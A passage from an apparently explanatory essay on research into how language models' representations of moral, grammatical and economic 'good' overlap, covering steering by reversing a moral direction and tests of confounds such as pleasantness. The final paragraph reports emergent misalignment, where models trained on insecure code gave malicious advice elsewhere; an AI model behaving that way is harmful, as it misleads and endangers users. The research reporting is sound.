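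Some changes to the prompt reduced the number of models with a significant effect. When the prompt defined economic value as a market price unrelated to morality or emotion, the effect remained significant in only 5 of the 19 models. A similar definition of grammar left the effect in 6 of 11. Asking the models to reason step by step removed the grammatical effect from all 11 and left the economic effect in 4. Giving examples of correct ratings did not help much, and for grammar it usually made the correlation stronger.

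Many of these models can therefore separate the kinds of good when they work through the question, but don't always do so when they answer immediately.

### Reversing the moral direction

Cho and colleagues built a moral direction from the difference between the open models' internal representations of 48 sentences about admirable acts and 48 about terrible ones. They built directions for grammar and economic value in the same way. The moral direction tracked people's ratings of 464 other scenarios. None of the three directions tracked the size of animals or the temperature of US states.

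In Qwen2.5 7B, the 68 grammar sentences' positions on the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of .75 in the layer where it was highest, so this figure exaggerates the typical overlap. As with the ratings, moral content affected the sentences' grammatical positions much more than grammatical errors affected their moral positions.

The economic direction was less consistent. In Qwen2.5 7B, its correlation with the moral direction was .37 in an early layer but −.80 in a middle one, where sentences about good deeds were at the cheap end. Two other models showed the same change of sign. The sign would not change if the models represented goodness on a single scale, and the researchers don't explain why it does.

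They then changed the models' representations while the models were rating sentences. If *x* is a representation and *d* is the moral direction, scaled to length 1, the new representation is

*x* − α(*x* · *d*)*d*.

Setting α to 1 removes the moral part of the representation, and setting α to 2 reverses that part. Removal didn't work reliably, so the experiments used reversal.

Reversal made the grammatical ratings of Qwen2.5 7B agree better with people's. It also raised the correlation between economic ratings and actual prices from .20 to as much as .55. Results for Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B were similar. This is the best evidence against a single general direction, because reversing such a direction should have ruined the grammatical ratings. The models seem to have separate information about grammar and price that moral information interferes with.

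It is still odd that reversal helped. Suppose the moral direction is (1, 0) and the grammatical direction is (0.6, 0.8), so they overlap. A well-formed sentence about a crime is at (−5, 5), and an equally well-formed one about a rescue is at (5, 5).

| | Crime | Rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar score before any change | 1 | 7 |
| After removing the moral part | 4 | 4 |
| After reversing the moral part | 7 | 1 |

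Removal makes the scores for the crime and the rescue equal, while complete reversal makes the crime score higher. But the reversal in Qwen2.5 7B was far from complete. When the researchers changed one layer at a time, the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's fell only from .92 to .68. The reversed information may have partly cancelled moral information that reached the answer by other routes. Those other routes could also explain why simple removal was too weak. Cho and colleagues say they are unsure of the reason, but suggest that models may store moral information redundantly.

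### Rare sentences, famous brands and dead rats

Other properties of the sentences could have produced the correlations. A model might rate crimes and grammatical errors low because both are unusual in text. Cho and colleagues measured how improbable each sentence was to Qwen2.5 7B. After they adjusted for this, the correlation between moral and grammatical ratings was still .49.

Expensive objects often have famous names, so the economic direction might have measured familiarity instead of price. The researchers rebuilt the direction with generic descriptions, such as "famous painting" in place of "Banksy painting", and its overlap with morality got stronger on average. However, the sentences they projected onto the rebuilt direction still contained brand names.

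Pleasantness is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, since crimes are unpleasant to read about. The researchers wrote new sentences that were pleasant or unpleasant but morally neutral, such as sentences about sinking into a hot bath or finding a dead rat. Across the 11 models with the grammatical effect, pleasantness correlated with grammatical ratings at .18 on average, compared with .37 for morality. Only one of the 11 correlations with pleasantness was significant.

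For economic value, pleasantness had a significant effect in 8 of 19 models. In Qwen2.5 7B, pleasantness correlated more strongly with economic ratings (.85) than morality did (.73). So pleasantness can't explain most of the grammatical effect, but it may explain much of the economic one. Even for grammar, the weaker effect of pleasantness could partly reflect milder sentences, since a dead rat is much less upsetting than a massacre.

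The researchers therefore also wrote sentences in which good people have bad days and wrongdoers have pleasant ones. In the grammar set, this reduced the correlation between morality and pleasantness, as rated by Claude Opus 4.8, from 1.00 to .57. In Qwen2.5 7B, moral and grammatical ratings still correlated at .30 after adjusting for pleasantness.

Cho and colleagues say they don't know why the influence runs mainly from morality to the other kinds of good, and that their prompts don't cover most uses of these models. They also argue that stronger models may still have the overlap internally and correct it before answering, because OpenAI's and Google's embedding models show it. This evidence is weak because the direction meant to represent grammaticality in OpenAI's embedding model barely measured it. That direction correlated at only .14 with people's grammaticality ratings, compared with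 .68 with their moral ratings.

### From matched senses to kinds of good

Text could link different kinds of good in the same ways that it can link pitch with brightness. Writers use "wrong", "poor" and "correct" for both conduct and grammar, and different kinds of praise tend to appear in similar sentences. Cho and colleagues suggest that the many uses of "good" create the overlap during training on text, and that later training may reinforce it by rewarding every kind of good answer in the same way.

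Models that had only been through the first stage of training showed the overlap in their representations. In Qwen2.5 7B, the overlap was about as large after this stage as in the finished model. But in Mistral Small 24B, the correlations before and after later training differed by more than 1, so one must have been positive and the other negative. Later training can evidently rearrange these directions greatly.

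But entanglement differs from a cross-modal correspondence. A model may call a high note bright, as most people do, but people don't think a sentence is ungrammatical because it describes a crime. A model that learned perfectly from human text would therefore have the correspondences but not the entanglement, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

This also helps reconcile Kozlowski and colleagues, who regard overlap as faithful to human meaning, with Cho and colleagues, who regard it as a defect. The question of whether winter is kind or cruel has no literal answer, so people probably fall back on whether they like winter. Whether a sentence has errors is a more definite question, and people can ignore how they feel about the sentence's content when they answer it. A model needs some overlap to answer the first question as people do, but that overlap must not affect its answer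 to the second.

The analogy with the senses is also limited because researchers can measure pitch in hertz and check whether a model orders notes correctly. Moral value has no such measure, so researchers have to rely on people's judgements, and people disagree more about moral value than about the order of notes.

Researchers could test the connection by measuring cross-modal matching and value entanglement in the same models. If shared wording causes both, the models that rely most on shared words to match pitch with height should also show the most value entanglement. If the models that are best at cross-modal matching show the least entanglement, both results may simply reflect how capable the models are.

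### Measuring and adjusting a model's values

When a model's representations of different kinds of good overlap, it is easy to mislabel what a direction measures. Fitz (2023), in *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, reported a fairness direction in vectors from an OpenAI model. He built it by adding up contrasts between responsible and irresponsible, joyous and sad, beneficial and harmful, and rewarded and punished. A sentence could therefore score as fair because it described someone happy. To show that a direction measures morality specifically, researchers need sentences that vary in morality but not in other kinds of good.

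Entanglement could also distort practical judgements. A model that marks essays might give an account of abuse a lower grade for grammar than an equally well-written account of a charity run. The results so far suggest this risk is greatest with smaller or older models that answer without reasoning.

Pushing a model's representations along a direction to adjust its values would have side effects wherever that direction overlaps with others. Removing the overlap first would reduce the side effects, but Kozlowski and colleagues found that it also makes the directions match people's judgements less closely. Suppressing moral information to improve grammatical ratings would be a worse tradeoff, and Cho and colleagues warn against it.

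A straight line may also be too simple. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes emotions as lying on a curve, with neutral at the bend. It proposes steering a model from one emotion to another through neutral, because steering directly between them may make the text less coherent.

Training could have wider side effects than steering. In research on emergent misalignment, models trained to write insecure code also began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Cho and colleagues suspect this happens because the kinds of good already overlap, so training a model to be bad in one way makes it bad in others. They haven't tested this yet, but if they are right, models with more value entanglement should become more broadly harmful after the same narrow training.
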